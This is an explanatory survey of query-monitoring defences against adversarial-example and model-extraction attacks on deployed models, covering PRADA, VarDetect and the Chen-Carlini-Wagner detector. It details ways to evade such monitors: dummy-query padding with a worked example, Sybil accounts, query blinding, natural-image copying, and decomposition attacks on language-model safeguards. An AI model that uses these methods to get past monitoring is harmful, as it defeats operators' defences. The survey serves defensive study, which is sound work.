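# Anomaly detection on incoming queries as a defence against adversarial attacks on deployed models

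## Query attacks and the case for watching incoming queries

Many machine-learning models run on a company's servers and answer anyone who sends them an input. For example, a customer might upload a photograph to get a label, or a mail program might submit a message to be checked for spam. An attacker usually has to use the same channel as ordinary customers. In a *query attack*, the attacker sends many inputs to a deployed model and learns from its answers. Anomaly detection on incoming queries defends against such attacks by keeping a record of past queries and looking for patterns that ordinary use rarely produces, instead of judging each input alone.

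Some attackers want the model to make a particular mistake, such as classifying a piece of malware as harmless. Others want to copy the model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, which researchers call *model extraction* or *distillation*. With language models, attackers often want help that the model's safeguards are meant to block. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, where the basic ideas are easiest to see.

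### What the attacker can see

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which f(x) is the label the model assigns to an input x. An adversarial example x′ lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x, but f(x′) differs from f(x). The limit ε has to be small enough that the true content stays the same, so a photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

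How hard such an input is to find depends on what the attacker can see. With *white-box access*, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can calculate which small change raises the model's error fastest. With *black-box access*, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the weights. A *soft-label* model returns its confidence scores along with its decision, while a *hard-label* model returns only the decision. Chen and colleagues regard the hard-label case as the most realistic, and point to commercial image-recognition services that return only a label.

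A system that returns only a verdict can still be very useful to an attacker who can query it often enough. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of VirusTotal, a Google service that checks an uploaded file with more than 60 security tools. A malware author could upload many variants and keep the one that the fewest tools detect.

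### Why the queries bunch together

Suppose an attacker is probing a black-box toy model that takes two numbers, a and b, so that every input is a point on a plane. The model outputs "go" when a + 2b is at least 10 and "stop" otherwise, but the attacker does not know this rule. The attacker starts with the point (2, 2), which gets "stop", and wants to find the smallest change that turns the output into "go".

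In the soft-label case, suppose the model also returns the sum a + 2b as its score. The attacker queries (2, 2), (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1), and gets back scores of 6, 6.1 and 6.2. These show that b counts for twice as much as a, so the attacker moves twice as far in b as in a and reaches the nearest "go" point at (2.8, 3.6), about 1.8 units from the start. The three queries are close together because real models are not linear. A distant query would reveal only the average slope over a long stretch, which may be a poor guide to the slope at the attacker's current point.

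With hard labels the attacker needs another method. Suppose the attacker knows that (8, 6) gets "go". The point halfway between it and (2, 2) is (5, 4), which also gets "go". The point halfway between (5, 4) and (2, 2) is (3.5, 3), which gets "stop", so the boundary must run between those last two queries. As the attacker keeps halving the interval, the distance between successive queries shrinks from 3.6 units to 1.8, then 0.9, then 0.45. After finding a point on the boundary, the attacker can work out which way the boundary runs by querying a ring of points very close to it, since those on one side get "go" and those on the other get "stop". The attacker can then move along the boundary towards (2, 2). If the boundary curves, the measured direction is accurate only nearby, so the attacker has to take a short step and measure again.

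Attacks on image models need far more queries. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Measuring the slope one number at a time would take 3,072 extra queries for every step. Practical attacks use fewer queries by sampling random directions around the current point, but the samples still have to lie close to it. Chen and colleagues describe a hard-label attack that starts from an image which already has the wanted label, then moves in small steps towards the original while checking that the label holds. The server receives a long run of near-copies of one picture.

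### Why judging single inputs disappointed

The obvious defence is to inspect each input and reject the adversarial ones. A detector that judges each query alone is called *stateless*, and for some years researchers put much of their effort into stateless detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them, from seven papers, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Some used a second neural network to separate natural images from altered ones. Others applied statistical tests, or added randomness to the model and checked whether its answer stayed the same.

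The tests covered attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, mainly because the inventors had tested them on weak attacks. One detector had caught 99% of adversarial images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and at that setting it also flagged 28% of natural images.

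An *adaptive attacker*, one who knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit, beat all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One scheme retrained the classifier with an extra category for adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial images from an attacker unaware of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained model directly, they succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before.

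Some of the apparent signals were artefacts of the dataset. One detector worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels of natural digit images are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks of the time changed them. That difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The tests also showed how easily a weak attack can make a detector look better than it is. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner tailored to the randomness-based detector still left 60% of the adversarial images detected. They evaded the detector only after working out why that attack had failed and building a different one.

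One objection to these tests is that the attackers knew too much. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) accept that an attacker may know the classifier completely, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of a detector placed beside it. That is a fair point about the most extreme tests, but the scheme with the extra category also failed against an attacker who knew the method without having the defender's weights or training images. This attacker trained a substitute model, attacked that, and fooled the defended model 98% of the time.

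Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for the disappointment. He proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, up to a factor of two in distance and ignoring the computation required. Most researchers had assumed that detection must be easier.

The argument is short. Suppose a detector labels a natural input x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels everything within distance ε of x. Out of this detector one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes up to ε/2:

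1. Give the input to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that point.

The search always finds a point, because the detector accepts the natural input x, which lies within ε/2 of the altered one. The label it returns is also correct. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, which is at most ε/2 from x, so the point lies within ε of x, where the detector makes no mistakes. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half that number. Conversely, a similar construction turns a robust classifier into a detector that works at twice the distance.

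The search in step 2 is too slow for this classifier to be deployed on a real network, but the classifier can be used to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is believable. A detector said to be 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at a given distance implies a classifier that is 90% robust at half that distance. For the distance in Tramèr's example, the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of their inventors had claimed such a breakthrough. Later re-evaluations broke many of these detectors.

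The theorem ignores computing time, so detection might still be easier in practice. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to gain robustness through slower computation. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument rests on what was known in 2021 and is not conclusive, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have a strong stateless detector.

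### The case for monitoring

Chen and colleagues had by then concluded from the failures that, if a finished adversarial example looks like any other input, the defender can try to detect the attacker while the example is still being made. This requires a *stateful* detector, which compares each query with earlier ones. Their argument depends on four claims, each of which has a weak point.

The attacks described above need many queries, but other methods may need fewer, and an attack that uses fewer queries leaves less to detect. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, therefore means little unless the tester also states how many queries the attacker was allowed.

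Those queries form a pattern because estimating a slope requires neighbouring samples. Most customers have no reason to send hundreds of near-copies of one picture, although those who submit video do, since consecutive frames are near-copies too. An attacker can also try *query blinding*, which disguises each query so that it no longer resembles the others but its answer remains useful. In the toy example, the attacker would need to replace the tight ring of probes with scattered points that somehow yield the same information.

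The host receives every query but doesn't necessarily know which ones belong together. It can keep past queries in a *query store*, either per account or for all users together, and look for a *collision*, which occurs when the detector judges a new query too similar to a stored one. With *Sybil accounts*, many accounts secretly run by one party, an attacker can spread a series of queries so thinly that no single account looks odd. A store for all users together can still find the match, but it requires more comparisons and creates more chances for queries from two innocent customers to collide. Storage also costs money, and Chen and colleagues note that keeping customers' images for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk.

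Finally, the host can refuse the query, delay the answer or close the account. Chen and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered the detector. They assume that an attacker can always open another account, but that each one has a cost, such as obtaining a valid credit card or phone number. On that view, the detector succeeds if it makes the attack expensive, and the natural measure is how many accounts the attacker uses before getting a working adversarial example.

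A longer attack gives the defender more chances to detect it. Even a poor detector that flags only one in a thousand attack queries will raise about ten alarms during an attack of 10,000 queries. A stateless detector lacks this advantage because it has to recognise the one finished adversarial input.

Honest customers who send many queries are also likely to trigger an alarm eventually. The *false-positive rate* can mean the share of legitimate queries that the detector flags or the share of legitimate users, and the two can differ greatly. If a detector wrongly flags one legitimate query in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends a thousand queries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A host that closed accounts at the first alarm would lose most of its heavy users.

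The same reasoning applies to language models, though the revealing pattern may be a shared purpose rather than near-identical inputs. In a *decomposition attack*, the attacker splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. A filter that checks one request at a time finds nothing to flag. *Batch-level monitoring*, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, at least lets the operator examine the related requests together.

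### What monitoring cannot reach

Some attacks involve no series of queries for a defender to detect. The most important is the *zero-query attack*, in which the attacker prepares an adversarial example offline on a substitute model and then uses it on the target. It relies on transferability, which means that an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task, even when the two learned from different data. The target's operator sees one ordinary-looking input and must judge it alone, so Tramèr's result applies in full. Chen and colleagues state that their approach cannot, by definition, detect such attacks.

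Zero-query attacks have drawbacks for the attacker. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, examples made on a substitute fooled an undefended target 98% of the time, but the average change was 5.1 on their scale of distortion, against about 2 for a direct attack. The attacker also had training data as good as the defender's. Query monitoring misses zero-query attacks, and defences against transferred examples miss query-based ones, so Chen and colleagues propose using both. The second defence could be, for example, training the model on adversarial inputs made with other models.

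Query monitoring can't detect trials that an attacker runs on a private copy of the model, whether the weights were stolen or published by the developer. Model extraction can give an attacker a similar advantage, though more slowly. Miller and colleagues explain that an attacker may copy a classifier through queries in order to find the copy's weak points and then exploit them in the original. These queries pass through the host's servers, so a detector has a chance to catch the copying. But someone who wants to copy the whole model has reason to spread the queries widely, and a search for near-duplicates could miss them. Once the copy exists, the attacker can search it for weak points without sending the host any more queries.

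### Who recommends it

Advocates of query monitoring sometimes present it as settled advice. In *MalProtect*, which introduces a stateful detector for malware classifiers, Rashid and Such (2023) write that a system "must monitor queries" to catch attacks and other dangers, citing earlier research. They add that researchers have regarded anomaly detection as "essential" for detecting misuse. Each statement has one citation, and the cited works make more cautious claims.

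*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda, is the source cited for the duty to monitor queries. It lists monitoring as one of its four main problems and says that "anomaly detection is essential in detecting malicious uses of ML systems". Malicious users prefer new methods because defenders easily recognise familiar ones, so a list of known attacks is not enough. An alarm could switch the system to a safe mode and call in a human. On models that outsiders can only query, the paper says only that a practical defence against limited-query attacks "may be possible", citing the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner. That detector, a research prototype, was the only evidence for the recommendation at that point.

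Rashid and Such cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for the claim that anomaly detection is essential, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same report for their own statement. The report's appendix mostly poses questions about hosted models. It suggests that developers might build tools to detect model extraction attempts automatically. It also asks how useful limits on the number or frequency of queries would be against attacks that recover training data, what drawbacks such limits would have, and how well a service provider can tell whether a use is malicious.

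Both documents set research priorities rather than advising operators on what to install, but their warnings apply directly to the detectors built since. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors to raise few false alarms, because people who receive too many stop responding. They also expect detection to become harder once attackers use machine learning to evade it. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers had paid relatively little attention to making AI-based defences robust against attackers who anticipate them.

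## PRADA and the first detectors for attempts to copy a model

Copying a model through its answers takes thousands of queries. It was the first attack for which researchers built detectors that examine a series of queries. By 2026 companies were looking for such copying in the traffic of commercial language models.

The first copying attacks looked easy to catch. In 2016, Tramèr and other researchers showed how to copy simple models using random inputs, which look like static when the model is an image classifier. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review, objected that such queries look nothing like legitimate images of any class, so every bot should stand out even if the attacker spread the queries over many bots sending ten each. Attackers who start from real images are harder to detect, and two research groups worked on detecting them in 2018.

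### Why copiers send synthetic inputs

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who has only a few real images of each class. The attacker submits these to the target model and trains a substitute model on the answers. The attacker then uses the substitute to alter the images so that they move towards a boundary between two classes, where the target's answers reveal most about how it separates them. The attacker submits the altered images, retrains the substitute and repeats the process.

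The synthetic images can make the copy agree with the original much more often. Juuti and colleagues tested an earlier attack of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, starting from ten real images per digit. The copy's agreement with the original rose from 40% to 95% after about 102,000 queries. In their own improved attack, better training gave 83% agreement before any synthetic queries, which then raised it to 98%. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, their best copy rose from 32% to 62.5%.

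These attacks usually alter each image by a fixed step. Many synthetic queries are therefore nearly the same distance from an earlier query, and PRADA checks for that regularity.

### How PRADA raises an alarm

Two earlier detectors had tracked how much of the range of possible inputs a customer explored, or how close the queries came to the boundaries between classes. Juuti and colleagues considered both unsuitable for neural networks, and pointed out that honest customers may explore widely too. PRADA instead looks at how each customer's queries relate to one another:

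1. The model labels the new query. PRADA measures its distance from the customer's stored queries with the same label, and records the smallest. For images, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values.
2. PRADA stores the new query for later comparisons only if it lies far enough from those already stored. The cut-off is the average of the stored queries' own smallest distances, minus one standard deviation, and it never falls.
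3. Once the customer has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average. It then tests whether the rest follow a bell curve, or normal distribution.
4. If the fit is too poor, PRADA raises the alarm.

The test in step 3 is the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard statistical check. It sorts the distances from smallest to largest as x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ and calculates

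W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average distance and the weights a₁ to aₙ reflect where sorted values from a bell curve should fall. W is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one. The defender chooses the threshold below which W triggers an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues expect honest traffic to pass because the distance between two random points in a bounded space is almost normally distributed. But PRADA records the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one, which that result does not cover. They observed a normal distribution for honest customers in their own data, and it may not hold elsewhere.

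### What the tests found

Juuti and colleagues ran two earlier attacks and two of their own. The table lists how many queries each attacker sent before the alarm.

| Model and threshold for W | False alarms | Random inputs, then boundary search | Fixed steps from real images | Steps towards random classes | Random colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
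| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of customer | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The attackers who started from real images sent 100 of them for digits and 430 for traffic signs before switching to synthetic ones. When PRADA caught these attackers, it did so within about 120 queries of the first synthetic image. The attacker who started with random static sent 5,000 static images without triggering an alarm. The distances between static images roughly fit the normal distribution that PRADA expects from legitimate traffic, and Juuti and colleagues counted static as legitimate in their tests.

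The paper's main claim of 100% detection with no false alarms covers only the two earlier attacks. On traffic signs, one of the new attacks took such large steps that the distances between its queries resembled those between natural images. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught it, but also caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that photographed each sign 30 times while approaching it. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

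Their false-positive rate is also easy to misread. They simulated honest customers sending about 6,000 queries each, cut each series into blocks of 50, and reported the share of blocks, not customers, with at least one alarm. At a rate of 0.6%, about half of all customers who sent 6,000 queries would trigger at least one alarm if the alarms fell evenly and independently. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking a suspect or secretly returning the second or third most likely label to spoil the copy. With the second response, an honest customer who triggered an alarm would get wrong answers without knowing it.

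### Comparing a batch with normal data

In *When Not to Classify*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) instead tested whether a batch of queries was improbable under a model of normal data. They extended a detector for single adversarial inputs from an earlier paper with the same main title (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017).

The detector records the activations (the outputs of a layer inside the network) that training images produce, and fits a probability distribution to them for each class. For a new query, it compares the class the network chose with the other class whose distribution best fits the activations. Suppose the network splits its confidence 90% to 10% between "7" and "1", but the fitted distributions split 20% to 80%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted split departs from the network's, is then about 1.36. If the fitted split were 95% to 5%, as for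 an ordinary 7, it would be about 0.02. Queries used to copy the model should score higher with each round, because they move towards the boundary between classes and become less typical of their class.

One score is weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues combined the scores in a batch. Averaging them worked fairly well, but a few very odd images may barely change the average. They got better results by dividing the batch into groups of five and raising an alarm if any group scored above the threshold. As batches grew, the chance that an attack batch outscored a normal one levelled off at about 95% with averaging but came closer to 100% with small groups.

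There is less evidence for Wang and colleagues' detector than for PRADA. They tested one attack on MNIST, did not test an attacker who adapted to the detector, and gave no false-positive rate for a fixed threshold. They also measured detection only from the fourth of six training stages. By that stage, adversarial examples made on the copy succeeded 80% of the time, so an alarm would have to come early in the stage to prevent much harm.

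The two detectors rely on different assumptions about legitimate traffic. Wang and colleagues assume it resembles the training data, and they took their normal queries from MNIST itself. Juuti and colleagues warn that such detectors may flag honest customers whose images come from elsewhere. They tested PRADA on digits from the US Postal Service and on Belgian traffic signs, which differ from the training images. PRADA accepts unfamiliar content, but it relies on each customer's queries varying irregularly, and the queries from the approaching car do not.

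PRADA doesn't test an account until it has sent about 100 queries, so an attacker could avoid the test by splitting 102,400 queries among roughly a thousand Sybil accounts. A model of normal data can still flag static from an account that has sent only ten queries.

### Padding the traffic with dummy queries

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries whose only purpose is to make the distances look normal. Suppose a copier has sent ten queries. Eight are altered images exactly 5 units from an earlier query, and two are real images at distances of 7 and 8. For these ten distances W is 0.54, well below the threshold of 0.95 that Juuti and colleagues also tried on digits. (The real detector would wait for more than 100 distances.) The attacker then adds 20 dummies:

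| Distance to nearest earlier query | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying queries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dummy queries | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The 30 distances now form a symmetrical hump around 5, and W rises to 0.96, so PRADA raises no alarm. The eight identical distances are still in the record, but the test measures only the overall shape. Chen and colleagues criticise PRADA for this reason.

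Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker padding queries to evade their detector would need between three and ten dummies for each useful query. On digits, one attack with 1,600 copying queries needed 14,274 dummies. These figures are lower bounds, because the simulation inserted suitable distances directly into the record without making images to produce them. When the researchers tried to make such images, simple methods such as adding random noise failed because the dummies created a second peak in the distribution of distances. Searching for suitable images one at a time soon required thousands of candidates for each dummy. Padding therefore makes copying slower and more expensive, but Juuti and colleagues accept that an attacker who can imitate normal distances will get past PRADA.

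### Why pixel distance is fragile

PRADA's measure of distance is another weakness. If a black image of 32 by 32 pixels has a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 64 pixels completely, a distance of 8 if black is 0 and white is 1. Changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.02 gives a distance of 0.64. A viewer would hardly notice either change, but an attacker can use small shifts or rotations to vary distances that a fixed step would leave identical.

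Chen and colleagues measured this effect in their own near-copy detector, not in PRADA. When the attacker disguised queries with strong changes of brightness, a version based on pixel distance detected the attack an average of 60 times before it succeeded, compared with 481 times for a version that used a learned measure of similarity. With milder changes, the two versions did equally well. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023) also rejected pixel distance in *PrivMon*, which detects attempts to extract information about training data. Some of those attacks rotate or shift an image, which can make the queries look as different from one another as ordinary queries do.

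### Copying with natural images

An attacker can copy a model without altering any images. In Knockoff Nets, an attack from 2019, the attacker submits ordinary photographs and trains a copy on the answers. No query is derived from another, so PRADA has no regular steps to detect. Atli, Szyller and colleagues, whose team included all four of PRADA's authors, state in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) that PRADA was not designed for this attack. They used 100,000 photographs to copy five models, and the copies reached between 75% and 97% of the originals' accuracy.

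*FDINet* (2023), which introduces a rival detector, contains a direct test of PRADA on four image collections. In batches of 500 queries, PRADA caught 97% to 100% of the attacks that altered real images step by step. The results for Knockoff Nets were much worse:

| Image collection | Knockoff Nets batches flagged | Legitimate batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 0% | 9% |
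| Faces | 3% | 6% |
| Skin cancer | 28% | 1% |

On three of the four collections, PRADA flagged honest traffic more often than the copier. A rival's test may not show PRADA at its best, but PRADA's own authors had described the same failure. The failure is also serious, because natural images often make better copies. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50,000 queries. Natural images gave a copy with about 80% accuracy, compared with 41% to 43% for synthetic ones.

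Later detectors again compared queries with normal data. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate the images a model was built for from general photographs. It recognised at least 93% of both attack queries and legitimate ones for four of their five models, but did little better than guessing for the fifth, which classified everyday objects. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, object that training the filter requires the attacker's images. The objection is only partly fair, since the filter did almost as well on photographs from a collection it had not seen.

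Pal and colleagues' own detector, VarDetect, compresses each image into 32 numbers and compares a customer's last 100 queries with the training data. When an attacker used natural images to copy a traffic-sign model, blocking them at the first alarm cut the copy's accuracy from 94% to 7%. Blocking did much less against an attacker who used altered versions of real clothing images, cutting the copy's accuracy from 85% to 76%.

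Attackers can also evade VarDetect by padding their queries with innocent ones. On clothing images, it caught attackers when 15% of their queries were meant to copy the model, but missed them at 5%, or 19 innocent queries for each useful one. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers, but the one used already flagged some honest customers on two of three image collections. Those customers had sent related images from classes the model had not been trained to recognise, such as unfamiliar traffic signs.

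Sadeghzadeh and colleagues instead measure how early in training the model's prediction for each query stopped changing, because predictions for easy images stop changing early and attacks include few such images. They report that their method outperforms PRADA and VarDetect by a large margin after only 100 queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still lists monitoring that adapts to diverse attacks as an open challenge.

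All these comparisons with normal data work only if the attacker lacks normal-looking images. Atli and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since anyone who knows a model's task can collect suitable images from search engines, public datasets or data vendors. They argue that such an attacker's queries would look like an honest customer's, making the copying "virtually undetectable". They recommend more work on watermarks and fingerprints, which cannot prevent copying but may let an owner recognise a stolen model once someone uses it.

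## The per-account similarity detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner

Someone copying a model can send any photographs that produce useful answers, but an attacker making an adversarial example has to end up with an image that looks like one particular picture. Chen and colleagues designed their detector to find the slight variations of that picture that the attacker submits along the way. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later tested the detector, which they call OSD, alongside three newer ones in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*.

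The design avoids two weaknesses of PRADA, which measures distance in pixels and tests only the overall distribution of distances between a customer's queries. Chen and colleagues use a learned measure of similarity and compare each new query only with the stored queries nearest to it. An attacker therefore gains little by padding an account with unrelated pictures, since this does not move the near-copies further apart.

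### From query to ban

The detector sits in front of an existing classifier, which needs no changes. It keeps a separate query store for each account and handles a new query as follows:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the query into a list of 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike should get similar lists.
2. The detector measures how far this list lies from those already stored for the account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
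3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack and clears the store. The host then bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.
4. If the average is above the threshold, the customer gets an answer and the new list joins the store. Old lists drop out after a fixed time, or once the store is full.

Because the detector averages over 50 neighbours, a customer can send a few near-copies of a picture without raising an alarm. Suppose that unrelated pictures are 3 units apart and near-copies are almost 0 units apart. If a customer has already sent five near-copies of a photograph among many other pictures, and now sends another, the average distance is 45 × 3 / 50 = 2.7, which is above the threshold of 1.44 that Feng and colleagues used. After 50 near-copies, the average is close to 0 and the detector raises an alarm.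 But someone who uploads video at 25 frames a second could reach that point in about two seconds of footage.

### Teaching a network which pictures look alike

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder with a *contrastive loss*, a score that is low when similar pictures get similar lists and different pictures get different ones. Each training step uses two pairs of pictures. The first pair is a picture and an altered copy of it, with lists eᵢ and eₚ. The second is two unrelated pictures, with lists eⱼ and eₙ. The loss is

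L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the distance between two lists and m is a margin that the designer chooses. The first term is the squared distance between the picture and its copy, so reducing it pulls the two together. On its own it would be useless, because the encoder could bring it to zero by giving every picture the same list. The second term prevents this by penalising unrelated pictures that lie closer together than m. Beyond m the penalty is zero, and training stops pushing them apart.

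Chen and colleagues set m² to 10, which makes the margin about 3.16. If a picture and its copy are 0.5 apart and two unrelated pictures are 2 apart, the loss is 0.25 + (10 − 4) = 6.25. If the unrelated pictures are 4 apart instead, the second term is zero and the loss is 0.25.

To build the encoder, Chen and colleagues took a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 76% accuracy, replaced its last layer with one that outputs the 256 numbers, and then trained it on the pairs. They made the altered copies with eight kinds of change: two sorts of random noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, scaling the pixel values, and adjusting brightness or contrast. The attacker discussed below uses the same eight changes to disguise queries, which affects how much some of the results prove.

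### Setting the threshold

The threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate queries that the detector flags. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 50 out of 50,000, if someone submitted them all in random order. They accept that an operator may need a lower rate, though some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples tolerated about 5%.

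They used the same calculation to choose 50 neighbours. With more neighbours, the threshold can be higher at the same false-positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries more widely. This benefit grows quickly up to about 50 neighbours and then levels off. Adding neighbours also delays the first alarm and slows the search.

A random stream of unrelated photographs is an easy test, however, because real customers may send long runs of pictures of one product or from one fixed camera. Adding queries to a store can only bring the 50 nearest neighbours closer, so a customer with a long history is more likely to trigger a false alarm than a new one. An operator who lengthened the store would have to set the threshold again.

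### One alarm in every 51 queries

The first tests used two existing hard-label attacks. NES estimates the gradient by sampling around the current image, and the Boundary Attack moves along the boundary between two classes. Each attack had to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label to a CIFAR-10 image without changing any colour value by more than 5% of its range. Chen and colleagues let the attacks continue after each alarm, as though the attacker had opened another account.

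Both attacks succeeded every time. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. If the attacker loses an account with each alarm, making one adversarial example uses up hundreds or thousands of accounts.

These alarm counts depend almost entirely on the number of queries. The detector clears its store after an alarm and needs 50 stored queries before it can judge another, so it can raise at most one alarm in every 51 queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies the detector to attempts to make a model perform a task the attacker chooses, gives the same limit. Dividing by 51 gives about 6,376 for the 325,200 queries and about 289 for the 14,720, so both attacks triggered an alarm at practically every opportunity.

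That is a good result for the encoder, but it also means that NES triggered 22 times as many alarms as the Boundary Attack because it sent 22 times as many queries. An attack that needs only 1,000 queries can trigger no more than 19 alarms, however good the encoder is.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) re-tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. The first alarm came after an average of 52 to 54 queries, and the detector flagged between 1.0% and 2.1% of all attack queries, roughly consistent with its limit of one flag per 51 queries. In one example, an attacker sent 328 queries and got answers to 322 of them. When attackers switched accounts after each alarm, they succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs, the same as with no detector.

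Li and colleagues treat this as a failure, because nearly every attack query gets an answer. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, they blame the fact that the store is cleared, which they attribute to the computation needed to compare queries. For Chen and colleagues, clearing the store loses nothing of value, because the host is about to close the account it belongs to. The two groups agree on how the detector behaves but disagree on whether a new account costs the attacker anything.

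### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues introduced query blinding, named after blind signatures, a cryptographic method for getting a document signed without showing it to the signer. A *blinding function* turns the attacker's picture x into one or more different-looking queries, and a *revealing function* estimates the answer for x from the answers to those queries. In the simplest case, the attacker sends one disguised query and uses its answer as the answer for x, since a darker photograph of a dog should still get the label "dog".

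A stronger disguise is harder to detect, but it also makes the answer a less reliable guide to the original. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, that the highest possible detection rate falls when the defender demands fewer false alarms or when the attacker spreads the queries more widely.

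In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's simplest model, the defender can't make up for well-spread queries by accepting more false positives. Every input is a single number, natural inputs cluster around the whole numbers, and the detector flags any query that rounds to the same whole number as an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise to a natural input. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 68% of the noisy queries if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and at most 38% if it has a standard deviation of 1. Allowing 5% false positives raises the 68% limit only to 70%.

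Chen and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector by disguising the queries of both attacks. They also tested a hybrid attack, which samples points far from the picture, trains a substitute model on the answers and then attacks the substitute. The table gives selected results, with query and alarm counts averaged over successful runs. The fifth column shows roughly how many alarms were possible.

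| Attack | Disguise | Successful runs | Queries | Queries ÷ 51 | Alarms | Alarms using pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Brightness, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 265 | 264 | 263 |
| NES | Pixel scaling, strong | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 504 | 88 |
| NES | Contrast, strong | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 375 | 85 |
| NES | Learned | 76% | 13,400 | 263 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary Attack | Brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 473 | not given |
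| Boundary Attack | Learned | 61% | 34,200 | 671 | 240 | not given |
| Hybrid | None | 14% | 8,192 | 161 | 82 | not given |

The simple disguises did not hide the attacks, since the detector still raised every alarm it could. Several also made the attack fail in nearly every run. With random noise added to its queries, NES succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Changes in brightness cut the Boundary Attack's success rate from 100% to 2%, because the attack chooses its step size from the local shape of the border, and the changes distorted its estimate of that shape. Taking many more samples for each estimate raised the success rate of NES with rotated queries from 7% to 50%, but it also raised the number of queries from 10,200 to about 295,000 and the number of alarms from 198 to 5,784.

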